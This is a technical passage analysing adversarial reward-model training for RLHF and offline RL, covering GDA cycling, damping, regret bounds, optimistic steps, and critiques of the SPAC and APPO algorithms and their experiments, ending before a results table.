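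Updating the reward and the policy at different speeds does not make them converge. With step sizes $\eta_x$ and $\eta_d$, the growth factor of simultaneous GDA is $\sqrt{1+\eta_x\eta_d}$, so step sizes of 0.01 and 1 diverge as fast as 0.1 for both. Taking ten reward steps per policy step is the same as taking one reward step ten times as long, because the reward's gradient, $x$, does not change between policy steps. Daskalakis and colleagues found similar behavior in a simulated GAN that only had to learn the mean of a normal distribution. Taking several discriminator steps per generator step narrowed the cycle but did not remove it, and neither did momentum or a gradient penalty.

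Mirror ascent adds $\eta d$ to the log-odds $u = \log\frac{1/2+x}{1/2-x}$ at each step. Near the saddle point $x \approx u/4$, so the rotation is slower, and with simultaneous steps at $\eta = 0.1$ the distance from the saddle point grows by 13% in 100 steps. In continuous time $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi) + \tfrac12 d^2$ is constant, so the orbit is again closed. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves a general theorem for a family of continuous-time learning rules that includes gradient steps and the exponential update, even when the players use different rules. In a two-player zero-sum game whose equilibrium mixes all available actions, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its start infinitely often. These rules can converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and neither player randomises in it.

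### Comparisons act as friction

Now add the comparisons that A won 80% of the time, with $\beta = 1$. The saddle point is $x = 0.3$, $d = 0$. The reward model's gradient is $x + \sigma(d) - 0.8$, which near the saddle point is approximately $(x - 0.3) + d/4$. The extra term $d/4$ pulls $d$ back towards zero, and the distance to the saddle point now changes by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1 - \tfrac{\eta}{4} + \eta^2}$$

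per step. At $\eta = 0.1$ this is 0.9925, so after 100 steps 47% of the distance remains. Alternating GDA avoids the $\eta^2$ and is left with 28%.

The friction in simultaneous GDA is of order $\eta$ and the outward push is of order $\eta^2$. Small steps therefore converge and large ones do not. The limit here is $\eta = 0.25$, and it grows in proportion to β. (Beyond $\beta = 5/3$ the saddle policy always gives A, so it sits at the edge of its range and there is nothing left to rotate.)

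The players' relative step sizes now matter a lot. If the policy takes steps of 0.01 and the reward model steps of 1, the distance shrinks by 5% a step without oscillating, because the reward model settles before the policy has moved far. If we swap the step sizes, the players spiral outwards despite the data, because the policy's step has to be below 0.25 to prevent this. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, prove a result in this direction for a policy that takes one step after many steps by its opponent. If the opponent's problem is strongly curved, the policy approaches a stationary point of its worst-case objective, where small changes no longer improve it. The squared gradient of that objective shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$ in the number of rounds $K$. They also warn that the method can cycle without this curvature.

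Alternating best responses still cycle at $\beta = 1$, despite the curvature. The reward model's best response is $d = -0.85$ to "always A" and $d = 3$ to "always B", so the policy keeps switching between the two. Fully training the reward model avoids this cycling only if the policy moves slowly. Above $\beta = 5/3$ the switching stops, because the reward model's best response to "always A" still favours A.

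### Friction only where people compared

The friction comes from the curvature of the preference loss. For a reward that is linear in some features, $r_\theta(q,a) = \theta\cdot\psi(q,a)$, the matrix of second derivatives of the averaged loss is

$$\nabla^2 L = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \sigma(\Delta_i)\big(1-\sigma(\Delta_i)\big)\,\delta_i\delta_i^\top, \qquad \delta_i = \psi(q_i,a_i^+) - \psi(q_i,a_i^-).$$

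The curvature is zero along any direction $v$ with $v\cdot\delta_i = 0$ for every comparison $i$. The reward model can change its scores along $v$ without changing its fit to the comparisons, so nothing slows the rotation.

A third answer, C, shows both behaviours in one game. Let the reference give A, B and C a third of the time each, and suppose people have compared only A and B. Write $x$ for half the difference between the policy's shares of A and B, $y$ for the policy's share of C minus one third, and $e$ for the reward of C minus the average reward of A and B. The relative value is then $x\,d + y\,e$, and

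$$f = \big[x\,d + \beta L(d)\big] + y\,e.$$

The game separates into two independent games, one in $(x,d)$ and one in $(y,e)$. With simultaneous GDA in these coordinates at $\eta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$, the error in $(x,d)$ falls to 47% of its initial value in 100 steps, while the error in $(y,e)$ grows by 64%. The split between A and B settles while the share of C swings increasingly widely.

This is awkward because uncovered responses like C are the reason for having an adversary. The max-min policy keeps C's probability at the reference's one third, but during training it rises and falls around that level.

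When few comparisons cover A and B, the updates behave much as they do with none. If only 1% of the comparisons concern A and B and the rest are on unrelated prompts, the curvature falls from 0.25 to 0.0025. Simultaneous GDA at $\eta = 0.1$ then diverges, and preventing this would require more than 40% of the comparisons to concern A and B. Alternating GDA still converges, but takes about 5,500 steps to halve the distance.

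### A KL penalty damps the other player

A KL penalty on the policy can also add friction. The penalty $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ has curvature $4\tau$ in $x$ at the reference, so without any data the factor per step for simultaneous GDA is $\sqrt{1 - 4\eta\tau + \eta^2}$. The players converge if $\eta < 4\tau$ and $\eta\tau$ is not much above one half, since a larger $\eta\tau$ makes the policy overshoot. At $\eta = 0.1$, a KL weight of 0.05 is enough for convergence, but 0.02 is not.

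Unlike the preference loss, this penalty acts in every direction, including directions that no comparison covers, but it also moves the saddle point. In the 80% example at $\beta = 1$, a KL weight of 0.05 lowers the policy's share of A from 80% to 78%, and a weight of 1 lowers it to 65%. The penalty also doesn't stop alternating best responses from flipping. Without data and with $\tau = 1$, the policy jumps between giving A 95% and 5% of the time.

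A related loop oscillates without any reward model. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study repeated preference tuning in which the current policy supplies part of the next round's data and part of the next reference policy. Let $m$ be the policy's share in the data, $\alpha$ its weight in the reference, and $s$ the strength of each update. Their example has three responses that beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, each winning with probability $1/2 + a$. The policy oscillates without converging if

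$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2 s^2 m^2}{3} > 1.$$

With 80% wins ($a = 0.3$), only on-policy data and a fixed reference, this happens for $s$ above 5.8, and their convergence theorem guarantees stability for $s$ below 3.8. If the reference always equals the current policy ($\alpha = 1$), each update is a mirror-ascent step with no fixed anchor, and no update strength is small enough for stability. The anchor serves the same purpose as the KL penalty above.

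They also iterated the formula on preference matrices derived from human ratings of language-model responses. On the 118 matrices that contained cycles, the swings grew on average with $\alpha$ and the product $s\,m$. They did not train language models. They produced the cycles by choosing a random quality criterion for each pair, so the experiment does not show how often human preferences are cyclic enough to cause these swings. On the 4,924 matrices with consistent rankings, the loop concentrated the policy on a single response as $\alpha$ or $s\,m$ grew. The adversarial game rotates even without cyclic preferences, because its two players have opposed interests.

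### Why the average is near the saddle point

Even when the players circle, the average of their positions can be close to the saddle point. The proof needs only the notion of *regret*, which is how much better a player would have done with the best single choice in hindsight. Over $T$ rounds,

$$R_\pi = \max_\pi \sum_t f(\pi,r_t) - \sum_t f(\pi_t,r_t), \qquad R_r = \sum_t f(\pi_t,r_t) - \min_r \sum_t f(\pi_t,r).$$

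In the sum $R_\pi + R_r$ the payoffs that the players actually received cancel:

$$R_\pi + R_r = \max_\pi \sum_t f(\pi,r_t) - \min_r \sum_t f(\pi_t,r).$$

Let $\bar\pi$ be the mixture that picks one of the $T$ policies at random, and let $\bar r$ give each response its average score over the $T$ reward models. The value is linear in the policy, so $f(\bar\pi, r)$ is exactly the average of $f(\pi_t,r)$. The preference loss is convex in the scores, so $f(\pi,\bar r)$ is at most the average of $f(\pi,r_t)$. Dividing by $T$ gives

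$$\max_\pi f(\pi,\bar r) - \min_r f(\bar\pi,r) \;\le\; \frac{R_\pi + R_r}{T}.$$

The left side is the duality gap of the averaged pair. If both regrets grow more slowly than $T$, the gap goes to zero, whatever path the players took.

Gradient steps have this property. For the policy in the example and any fixed alternative $x^\ast$, the update gives

$$(x_{t+1}-x^\ast)^2 \le (x_t - x^\ast)^2 - 2\eta\, d_t(x^\ast - x_t) + \eta^2 d_t^2.$$

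The inequality holds because clipping $x$ to its range only brings it closer to $x^\ast$. Summing over all rounds shows that the policy's regret is at most $\frac{(x_1-x^\ast)^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta}{2}\sum_t d_t^2$, and the same argument works for the reward model. With $\eta = 2/\sqrt T$, the duality gap of the average is at most $18.5/\sqrt T$ from any starting point in the example. Guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 therefore takes about 34,000 steps, although the bound is loose.

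Alternating GDA does better. Each policy step adds $\eta d_t$ to $x$, so the average of $d$ equals the total change in $x$ divided by $\eta T$. On the orbit of radius 0.1, this average is at most 0.002 after 1,000 steps. Bailey and colleagues show that an alternating-gradient player's regret against a fixed alternative $x^\ast$ never exceeds $\|x^\ast - x_0\|^2/\eta$, whatever the opponent does and however long the game lasts. Their theorem assumes that the players' strategies are unbounded.

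Best responses do not have low regret in general. In the example without data, averaging happens to give the right answer because the policy spends half its rounds at each extreme. In the 80% example at $\beta = 1$, the policy also alternates between the extremes, so the average policy chooses A half the time. This is the reference policy, whose worst-case value is 0.50, compared with 0.69 for the max-min policy.

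### Deploying an average

To deploy the mixture $\bar\pi$, developers would have to save checkpoints during training and pick one at random for each request, rather than average their weights. A hundred checkpoints of a seven-billion-parameter model take up about 1.4 terabytes at two bytes per weight, and all of them must be available to serve requests. Developers could instead train a single model to imitate the mixture, but that would introduce another approximation.

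Averaging the weights takes little compute but has no such guarantee, because the value is linear in the response probabilities and not in the network's weights. Daskalakis and colleagues rule it out for neural networks for a similar reason. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, raise the same objection to RLHF methods that enforce a safety limit through a multiplier that changes during training. The guarantee holds on average over training, but developers release one model. They replace the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty.

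The mixture's guarantee also holds only on average over random draws of a checkpoint. In the flipping example, the mixture has relative value zero under any reward, but each checkpoint gives one answer every time. If people strongly prefer A, half of the checkpoints have relative value −1.5 and the other half have +1.5.

### Steps that look ahead

The final policy, or *last iterate*, can converge if the players correct for the rotation. *Extragradient* steps correct for it by having both players take a provisional step, compute their gradients there, and then apply those gradients from the original position. In the example without data, the squared factor per step becomes $1-\eta^2+\eta^4$, which is below 1 for any $\eta$ between 0 and 1. Each update requires two rounds of sampling and scoring.

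*Optimistic* GDA saves the second round by using the previous gradient to predict the next one:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 2\eta d_t - \eta d_{t-1}, \qquad d_{t+1} = d_t - 2\eta x_t + \eta x_{t-1}.$$

For $\eta$ up to one half, the factor per step is $\sqrt{\tfrac12\big(1+\sqrt{1-4\eta^2}\big)}$. At $\eta = 0.1$ the factor is 0.995, so with optimism the distance shrinks by 0.5% a step instead of growing by 0.5%. At $\eta = 0.4$ it shrinks by 11% a step, while simultaneous GDA would increase it by 8%. Optimism requires storing one old gradient per player.

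The table gives the share of the initial distance that remains after 100 steps at $\eta = 0.1$, calculated from the long-run factor near the saddle point. For mirror ascent, distance is measured in log-odds, and the reward model takes ordinary gradient steps at the same time.

| Update | No comparisons | 80% for A, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating best responses | flips for ever | flips for ever |
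| Simultaneous GDA | 164% | 47% |
| Mirror ascent for the policy | 113% | 31% |
| Alternating GDA | 100% | 28% |
| Extragradient | 61% | 17% |
| Optimistic GDA | 60% | 17% |

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that optimistic steps converge in the last iterate for games of the form $x^\top\! A\,y$. *Interaction Matters* (2018) showed that this convergence is exponentially fast when $A$ is square and has full rank, with a step size that does not depend on the target accuracy. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) showed that plain mirror descent can fail even in games of this form with a single solution, and that an extra-gradient step restores convergence in a wider class that includes some nonconvex problems.

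Outside such classes, convergence does not guarantee a saddle point. *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis and Panageas, 2018) shows that, with small steps and under mild conditions, simultaneous GDA can settle at every local saddle point and at some points that are not saddle points. Optimistic GDA can settle at all of these points and at some others.

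A small change to the example shows how this happens. Let $f = x\,d + 0.05\,x^2 + 0.125\,d^2$. The point $x = d = 0$ is then not a saddle point, because $x = 0$ is the policy's worst choice against $d = 0$. Simultaneous GDA at $\eta = 0.1$ converges to it anyway, because the damping from the reward model's $0.125\,d^2$ term is stronger than the policy's push away from $x = 0$ from the $0.05\,x^2$ term. A training run that has stopped oscillating may have stopped at such a point.

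Liu, Wu and colleagues add the missing curvature in their second algorithm, which penalises both players for moving away from a temporary anchor, solves the resulting game with extragradient steps, then moves the anchor and repeats. Convergence to a stationary point requires that the players' combined update never points away from at least one solution, which is hard to check for a neural network. Their theorem covers a randomly chosen iterate, not the final one. They tested this algorithm on a synthetic exploration task, but used the simpler method without look-ahead for their language-model test, which had 70 million parameters.

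### Optimism in RLHF

Li and colleagues give a last-iterate result for RLHF with fixed reward models and a different opponent. The policy maximises a helpfulness reward with a KL penalty, subject to minimum average scores on some safety rewards. The opponent is a set of non-negative multipliers, one for each safety requirement. Each multiplier rises when the policy falls short of the corresponding requirement and falls when the policy exceeds it.

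The algorithm keeps a predicted and an actual version of both the policy and the multipliers. It predicts the new policy from the old multipliers and the new multipliers from the old policy's scores, then uses each prediction to update the other player. If the policy can be any distribution over responses, the KL divergence of the actual policy from the optimal one, plus the squared error of the multipliers, shrinks geometrically. This result assumes that rewards are bounded, that some policy satisfies every requirement by some margin, and that the reference policy gives every response at least some minimum probability. For policies with limited parameters and noisy gradients, the algorithm provably converges to a neighbourhood of the optimum whose size depends on the resulting errors.

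Their example has one prompt and two answers. The helpful answer earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0. The safety requirement caps the helpful answer's probability at 30%, which is also its probability under the reference policy. The KL weight is 0.05 and both players use a step size of 0.6. The standard method oscillates without converging, while the optimistic method reaches the optimum. The friction calculation is consistent with this oscillation if the players in the standard method update simultaneously. The KL weight would have to exceed $0.6 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.126$ to damp the rotation, and at 0.05 the distance from the optimum grows by about 2% per step.

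They also trained a seven-billion-parameter model on a publicly available safety dataset, using PPO to update the policy and applying the optimistic correction only to the multiplier. They chose large step sizes to make the standard method unstable. The optimistic version met the safety requirement and kept a competitive reward, while the standard method ended with worse safety scores. The final evaluation used the same kind of learned reward and safety models as the training, so it is a better measure of stability than of quality. The experiment also does not show how much the optimistic correction helps at ordinary step sizes.

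None of this covers an adversarial reward model directly. In Li and colleagues' game, the objective is linear in a few multipliers, and the algorithm can compute their update exactly from the average safety scores. An adversarial reward model has millions or billions of weights. The preference loss is convex in the reward scores but generally not in those weights, so the convergence proof does not apply.

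## SPAC and APPO: a gradual policy against a fully trained adversary

When both players in the two-answer game switch to their best responses, the policy flips between A and B forever. The policy's jumps keep the cycle going. If the policy moves gradually, the game settles even if the reward model trains to its best response in every round.

In the example where A won 80% of the comparisons, with $\beta = 1$, the policy starts at the reference. In each round the reward model moves to its best response and the policy takes one mirror-ascent step of size $\eta = 0.1$. The first reward model is the ordinary fitted one, with $d = 1.386$. The first policy step raises A's share to 53%, and the reward model then lowers A's lead. The share reaches 69% after 10 rounds, 75% after 20, and is within a point of the saddle point's 80% after about 40. Near that point the remaining distance shrinks by 6.4%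 a round, so 100 rounds leave about 0.1% of it. Mirror ascent left 31% when the reward model took only one small gradient step per round. However, each policy step now requires a complete round of reward training. The step size also has to stay below about 3.1, or the policy overshoots and oscillates.

Without any comparisons, the policy keeps oscillating but stays close to the max-min policy. If it starts with a 60% share of A, it ends up alternating between 45% and 53%, because the reward model flips between $d = -3$ and $d = 3$. The width of this band is proportional to the step size.

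The same asymmetry helps in general, because a reward model that plays its best response in every round does at least as well as any fixed reward model would have, so its regret is never positive. The duality gap of the averaged pair is then at most the policy's regret divided by the number of rounds. Mirror ascent keeps that regret low against any sequence of rewards, including one chosen to hurt the policy.

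### The pattern in offline reinforcement learning

SPAC and APPO take this scheme from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a log of past decisions without acting itself. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call their algorithm ATAC. The log holds states, actions, observed rewards and next states, all produced by a behaviour policy $\mu$ that plays the part of the reference. The adversary is a *critic* $f(s,a)$, an estimate of the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It minimises

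$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu}\big[f(s,\pi) - f(s,a)\big] + \beta\,\mathcal{E}(\pi, f),$$

where $f(s,\pi)$ is the average of $f$ over the policy's own actions in state $s$. The first part estimates how much better the policy is than $\mu$, and the critic pushes it down. The second part, $\mathcal{E}$, is the squared *Bellman error*, the mismatch between $f(s,a)$ and the observed reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The observed rewards limit the critic here, as the comparisons limit the reward model in RLHF.

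In each round the critic fully minimises this loss, and the policy then takes one mirror-ascent step using the critic's values in place of rewards. After the last round the algorithm returns a uniform mixture of all the policies. With $\beta$ growing like $N^{2/3}$ in the number of logged steps $N$, the mixture falls short of any well-covered competitor by at most an error that shrinks like $N^{-1/3}$, plus the policy's average regret. A hard constraint on the critic would make the error shrink like $N^{-1/2}$, but Cheng and colleagues set it aside because it is hard to implement.

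Their other guarantee is that, for any $\beta$ that grows more slowly than $N$, the mixture is no worse than the behaviour policy $\mu$, apart from errors that vanish with more data and more rounds. This holds even if the critic is badly wrong, because $\mu$ has a relative value of zero under every critic. At $\beta = 0$, where the critic does not use the observed rewards, the algorithm just imitates $\mu$.

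For neural networks, Cheng and colleagues approximate the fully trained critic by giving it a step size 1,000 times the policy's. They tested this on 24 datasets of simulated robot control, with ten random seeds each. Because their theory covers only the mixture, they reported both the final policy and the best of nine saved checkpoints. On a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance, the final policies averaged 57.8 and the best checkpoints 64.3. On a dataset where a robot hand turns a pen, the final policy scored 43.7 and the best checkpoint 73.9.

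Selection explains part of this difference, since the highest of nine noisy scores tends to be too high, and Cheng and colleagues tuned $\beta$ separately for the two measures. They also tuned $\beta$ by running policies in the simulator, which an agent restricted to logged data could not do. On the datasets of human demonstrations and those produced by imitating them, neither ATAC nor any competing algorithm improved on the behaviour policy.

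### SPAC: both players in one loss

Ji and colleagues replace the observed rewards with human comparisons. A language model's whole response counts as one action, after which the episode ends, so the critic is simply a reward model. In theory, a round of SPAC has two lines:

$$r_t = \arg\min_r \big[V_r(\pi_t) - V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta L(r)\big], \qquad \pi_{t+1}(a\mid q) \propto \pi_t(a\mid q)\, e^{\eta\, r_t(q,a)}.$$

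(Ji and colleagues write $1/\eta$ for the step size $\eta$.) This is awkward for a language model. Developers would have to keep a reward model in memory next to the policy, nobody can compute the exponential formula over all possible texts, and Ji and colleagues warn that training two players at different speeds can be unstable. A change of variables, like the one behind DPO, avoids all of this. Solving the policy's formula for the reward gives

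$$r_t(q,a) = \frac1\eta \log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(a\mid q)}{\pi_t(a\mid q)} + \frac1\eta\log Z_t(q),$$

where $Z_t(q)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. It depends on the prompt but not on the response. So every reward model determines a next policy, and every candidate for the next policy determines a reward, up to a constant for each prompt. Write $s_\pi(q,a) = \frac1\eta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid q)}{\pi_t(a\mid q)}$ for the reward that belongs to a candidate $\pi$. Both parts of the reward model's loss use only differences between responses to the same prompt, so the constant drops out:

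$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\min_\pi\; \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\big[s_\pi(q_j,a_j) - s_\pi(q_j,a_j')\big] \;-\; \frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log\sigma\big(s_\pi(q_i,a_i^+) - s_\pi(q_i,a_i^-)\big).$$

Here $a_j$ is a response newly sampled from the current policy and $a_j'$ is a reference response. The sum weighted by $\beta$ is the DPO loss with the current policy in place of the fixed reference policy. The other sum makes the current policy's responses less likely relative to the reference responses.

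The loss no longer looks like a game, because one network now represents both the policy and the adversary. If the adversary lowers a response's score, the next policy gives that response less often, and minimising the loss makes both changes at once. In the two-answer example, minimising the loss from the reference gives $s_\pi(A) - s_\pi(B) = 1.386$. At $\eta = 0.1$ the log-odds of A therefore rise by 0.139 and its share becomes 53%, as in the two-line version.

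After the change of variables, the loss also no longer keeps rewards between $-R$ and $R$, even though the theory assumes this bound. If the comparisons give no information about a response $a_j$, the policy can keep lowering the loss by pushing the probability of $a_j$ towards zero.

### What the log-sigmoid changes

The log-sigmoid that let Ji and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1 turns the adversarial part of the loss into

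$$-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\log\sigma\Big(\tfrac12 s_\pi(q_j,a_j^+) + \tfrac12 s_\pi(q_j,a_j^-) - s_\pi(q_j,a_j)\Big).$$

The reference score is now the average over the two responses in the dataset, and this part of the loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient with respect to a policy response's score is half the original when that score equals the reference, 5% when it is three points lower, and about 1/150 when it is five points lower.

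The smoothing also moves the saddle point. In the two-answer example at $\beta = 1$, the saddle-point policy gives A 80% of the time under the original loss. Under the smoothed loss it always gives A, and the reward model still scores A 0.16 points ahead. The original loss needs a weight of about 2 to produce a similar result ($d = 0.20$). So for responses that score near the dataset's, the smoothing roughly doubles the weight on the comparisons, far less than the growth with $\sqrt n$ that the theorem requires.

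### What the theorem bounds

Let $\pi^\star$ be the optimal policy and $\pi_1$ the initial one. Ji and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the mixture of the $T$ policies falls short of $\pi^\star$ by at most a constant times

$$\mathfrak{C}\kappa\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} \;+\; R\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} \;+\; R\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\|\pi_1)}{T}},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies and $\delta$ the probability that the bound fails.

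The $\mathfrak{C}\kappa$ term comes from having only $n$ comparisons. It grows with the coverage coefficient $\mathfrak{C}$ and with $\kappa$, which is large when the Bradley–Terry curve is nearly flat at the ends of the reward range. For $R = 3$, $\kappa$ is about 22. The second $1/\sqrt n$ term comes from the noise in estimating a policy's value from $n$ sampled responses.

The $1/\sqrt T$ term is the policy's regret, which arises because the policy moves gradually. In the two-answer example, with an optimal policy that always gives A, the KL divergence is $\log 2$. Without its constant factor, the regret term is 1.4 after three rounds, while the largest possible gain over the reference is 1.5. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take more than 600 rounds.

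A lemma in the proof is too strong as printed, because it bounds the squared error of every reward model in the class by a quantity that shrinks like $1/n$. In the example, this would require the constant reward $d = 0$ to approach the true value of 1.386 as the number of comparisons grows. The proof needs only a weaker inequality, with an extra term for how much worse a reward model fits the comparisons than the true reward does. The adversary's loss can absorb that term. The theorem's rate still holds with this change, but the weight that achieves it is larger by a factor of $\kappa^2$, which is about 490 at $R = 3$.

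### Three rounds on a seven-billion-parameter model

Ji and colleagues started from a supervised fine-tuned Mistral-7B and split about 60,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4 into three equal parts. In each round, the current policy generated one response to each of 20,000 prompts, and two passes of training produced the next policy. DPO was trained for two passes over all the comparisons at once.

SPAC's average over the six benchmarks rose from 63.05 after the first round to 64.35 after the second and 64.47 after the third. SPIN, which here imitated the better response in each comparison, fell from 62.68 to 62.34 and then to 60.57. The table breaks down the final scores. Other developers trained Zephyr with DPO from the same starting model on the same dataset.

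| Benchmark | Starting model | DPO | Zephyr | SPIN, round 3 | SPAC, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 58.11 | 62.20 | 63.40 | 57.59 | 65.10 |
| HellaSwag | 82.15 | 84.65 | 84.34 | 81.72 | 85.09 |
| MMLU | 59.78 | 60.22 | 59.77 | 57.75 | 60.18 |
| TruthfulQA | 43.03 | 49.52 | 55.14 | 53.97 | 55.78 |
| Winogrande | 77.90 | 79.08 | 77.58 | 77.51 | 79.79 |
| GSM8k | 39.65 | 36.01 | 33.51 | 34.87 | 40.86 |
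| Average | 60.10 | 61.95 | 62.29 | 60.57 | 64.47 |

Nearly three quarters of SPAC's lead over DPO comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems. The lead on TruthfulQA is fragile, because the two DPO-trained models differ by 5.6 points there and SPAC is only 0.6 ahead of the better one. The lead on GSM8k is more convincing, because both DPO models and the final SPIN model fell below the starting model while SPAC rose slightly above it. Ji and colleagues suggest that training on comparisons without any mathematics makes a model forget some of what it knew, and that pessimism limits the loss. But SPIN is the $\beta = 0$ case of the same game, in which the comparisons don't restrain the adversary at all, and its score still fell.

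Pessimism also cannot explain SPAC's lead after the first round, when it had trained on a third of the comparisons. In that round the policy is still the reference, so in theory the adversarial terms cancel and SPAC should be equivalent to DPO. They did not cancel in the experiment because stronger models had written the reference responses. The extra term therefore trained the policy to write more like those models, as SPIN does, and SPIN scored only 0.4 below SPAC after one round. The experiment has no DPO baseline trained for three rounds, so it cannot separate the effect of the adversary from that of repeated training.

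A training loss near zero is evidence that SPAC was not close to convergence, although Ji and colleagues take it, along with the small gain in the third round, as a sign that it was. If the game had converged, the next policy would equal the current one, every log-ratio would be zero, and the smoothed loss at $\beta = 1$ would be $2\log 2 \approx 1.39$. A loss near zero means that the policy still changed substantially on its training examples. The plateau in the benchmark scores is better evidence of convergence, but it covers only one round.

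It is also unclear how gradually the policy changed. The training settings include a parameter of 0.1, which seems to be $1/\eta$. If so, the step size was 10, and a one-point lead in reward would multiply a response's odds by about 22,000. In that case, the policy could change gradually only because training in each round stopped well short of the minimum.

### APPO: an adversary that chooses action values

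In robot control, a trajectory has many steps, and estimating $V_r(\pi)$ for a new policy normally means running that policy. Kang and Oh first describe a version of APPO that does this in every round, once to retrain the reward model and again to work out which actions lead to high reward. Their main algorithm needs no new trajectories. It relies on an identity known as the performance difference lemma:

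$$V_r(\pi) - V_r(\mu) = \sum_{h=1}^H \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu}\big[Q_h(s,\pi) - Q_h(s,a)\big].$$

Here $\mu$ is the reference policy, $H$ is the number of steps, and the *action value* $Q_h(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from step $h$ on if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. The right-hand side averages only over states and actions in the reference policy's recorded trajectories.

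So the adversary can choose the action values $f_h$ directly. They imply a reward for every step:

$$r_h(s,a) = f_h(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[f_{h+1}(s',\pi)\big].$$

If an action has a value of 5 and the next state is worth 3 on average, the implied reward for that step is 2. The consistency loss sums these implied rewards over each of two trajectories and compares the difference between the sums with the difference under the fitted reward $\hat r$. The policy then takes a mirror-ascent step directly on the action-value function $f$. In exchange, APPO needs a model of which state follows which action, which it fits to unlabelled trajectories. For a language model that answers a single prompt, the horizon $H$ is 1 and $f$ equals $r$. In theory, APPO then differs from SPAC only in its consistency loss, which is the absolute difference from $\hat r$.

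### Why APPO needs so many trajectories

Kang and Oh prove that the mixture of APPO's policies comes within $\epsilon$ of the optimal policy if the number of rounds $T$, of labelled pairs $M$ and of unlabelled trajectory pairs $N$ are of the order of

$$T \sim \frac{R^2H^2\log|\mathcal A|}{\epsilon^2}, \qquad M \sim \frac{C_{\text{TR}}^2\,\kappa^2 H\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}, \qquad N \sim \frac{R^4H^5\log|\mathcal A|\,\log(H|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{\epsilon^4}.$$

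Here $|\mathcal A|$, $|\mathcal R|$ and $|\mathcal F|$ count the possible actions, reward functions and value functions, and $R$ bounds the total reward of a trajectory. Halving the error $\epsilon$ takes four times as many labels and rounds, but 16 times as many unlabelled trajectories. The number of trajectories grows as $1/\epsilon^4$ because the policy changes gradually. After $t$ rounds the policy is built from $t$ earlier value functions, so more rounds allow more possible policies, and there must be enough recorded trajectories to evaluate all of them. For 25 steps, $R = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives about $10^{11}$ trajectory pairs, ignoring logarithms and constants.

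The algorithm of Zhan and colleagues needs the same number of labels as APPO, up to constant factors, and its number of unlabelled trajectories grows only with $1/\epsilon^2$. APPO needs more unlabelled trajectories but avoids that algorithm's intractable optimisation.

The proof splits the shortfall in each round into three parts. Write $W_r(\pi) = V_r(\pi) - V_r(\mu)$ for the relative value and $r_t$ for the adversary's reward in round $t$. Then

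$$W_{r^\star}(\pi^\star) - W_{r^\star}(\pi_t) = \underbrace{W_{r^\star}(\pi^\star) - W_{\hat r}(\pi^\star)}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{W_{\hat r}(\pi^\star) - W_{r_t}(\pi^\star) + W_{r_t}(\pi_t) - W_{r^\star}(\pi_t)}_{\text{adversary}} + \underbrace{W_{r_t}(\pi^\star) - W_{r_t}(\pi_t)}_{\text{regret}}.$$

The estimation part is the error of the fitted reward on the optimal policy's trajectories, and it falls as people label more pairs. Mirror ascent controls the regret part. The adversary part needs the condition on the weight. The rewards $\hat r$ and $r_t$ can differ on the optimal policy's trajectories by at most $C_{\text{TR}}$ times their difference $\mathcal E(r_t;\hat r)$ on the reference's trajectories, and a weight $\beta > C_{\text{TR}}$ makes the consistency penalty at least that large. Since $r_t$ is the adversary's best choice against $\pi_t$,

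$$W_{r_t}(\pi_t) + \beta\,\mathcal E(r_t;\hat r) \;\le\; W_{r^\star}(\pi_t) + \beta\,\mathcal E(r^\star;\hat r).$$

Together these bound the adversary part by $\beta\,\mathcal E(r^\star;\hat r)$, which is small when the fitted reward is close to the true one.

The bound on the difference between two rewards holds for any policy, with that policy's own largest probability ratio in place of $C_{\text{TR}}$. If a policy makes no trajectory more than $\beta$ times as likely as the reference does, the adversary cannot improve its objective by moving away from the fitted reward $\hat r$, because the penalty is at least as large as the gain. Until the policy exceeds that ratio, the adversary's best response is therefore $\hat r$, and the policy trains as it would in ordinary RLHF.

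This matters when the labelled pairs omit an answer that the reference policy often gives. In the game with a third answer, people compared only A and B, while the reference gives C a third of the time. A policy that always gives C has a ratio of 3, so at any weight above 3 the adversary leaves C's score at its fitted value, even though no comparison supports it. In SPAC's theoretical game, the reward model would lower C's score to the bottom of its range. Kang and Oh's theorem excludes this case by assuming that the reference policy produced the labelled pairs, so people would also have compared C.

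### Meta-World: wins on buttons, losses on sweeping

Kang and Oh tested a neural-network version of APPO on Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm presses buttons, opens drawers and moves objects. This version uses the recorded next state instead of a fitted transition model. A program, rather than people, labelled 500 or 1,000 pairs of recorded 25-step movements by their true reward, and marked a pair as a tie when the rewards differed by less than 12.5.

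The most informative baseline, MR, uses the same reward model as APPO but trains the policy with IQL, an offline method without an adversarial reward. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five seeds. The last column shows IQL trained on the true reward.

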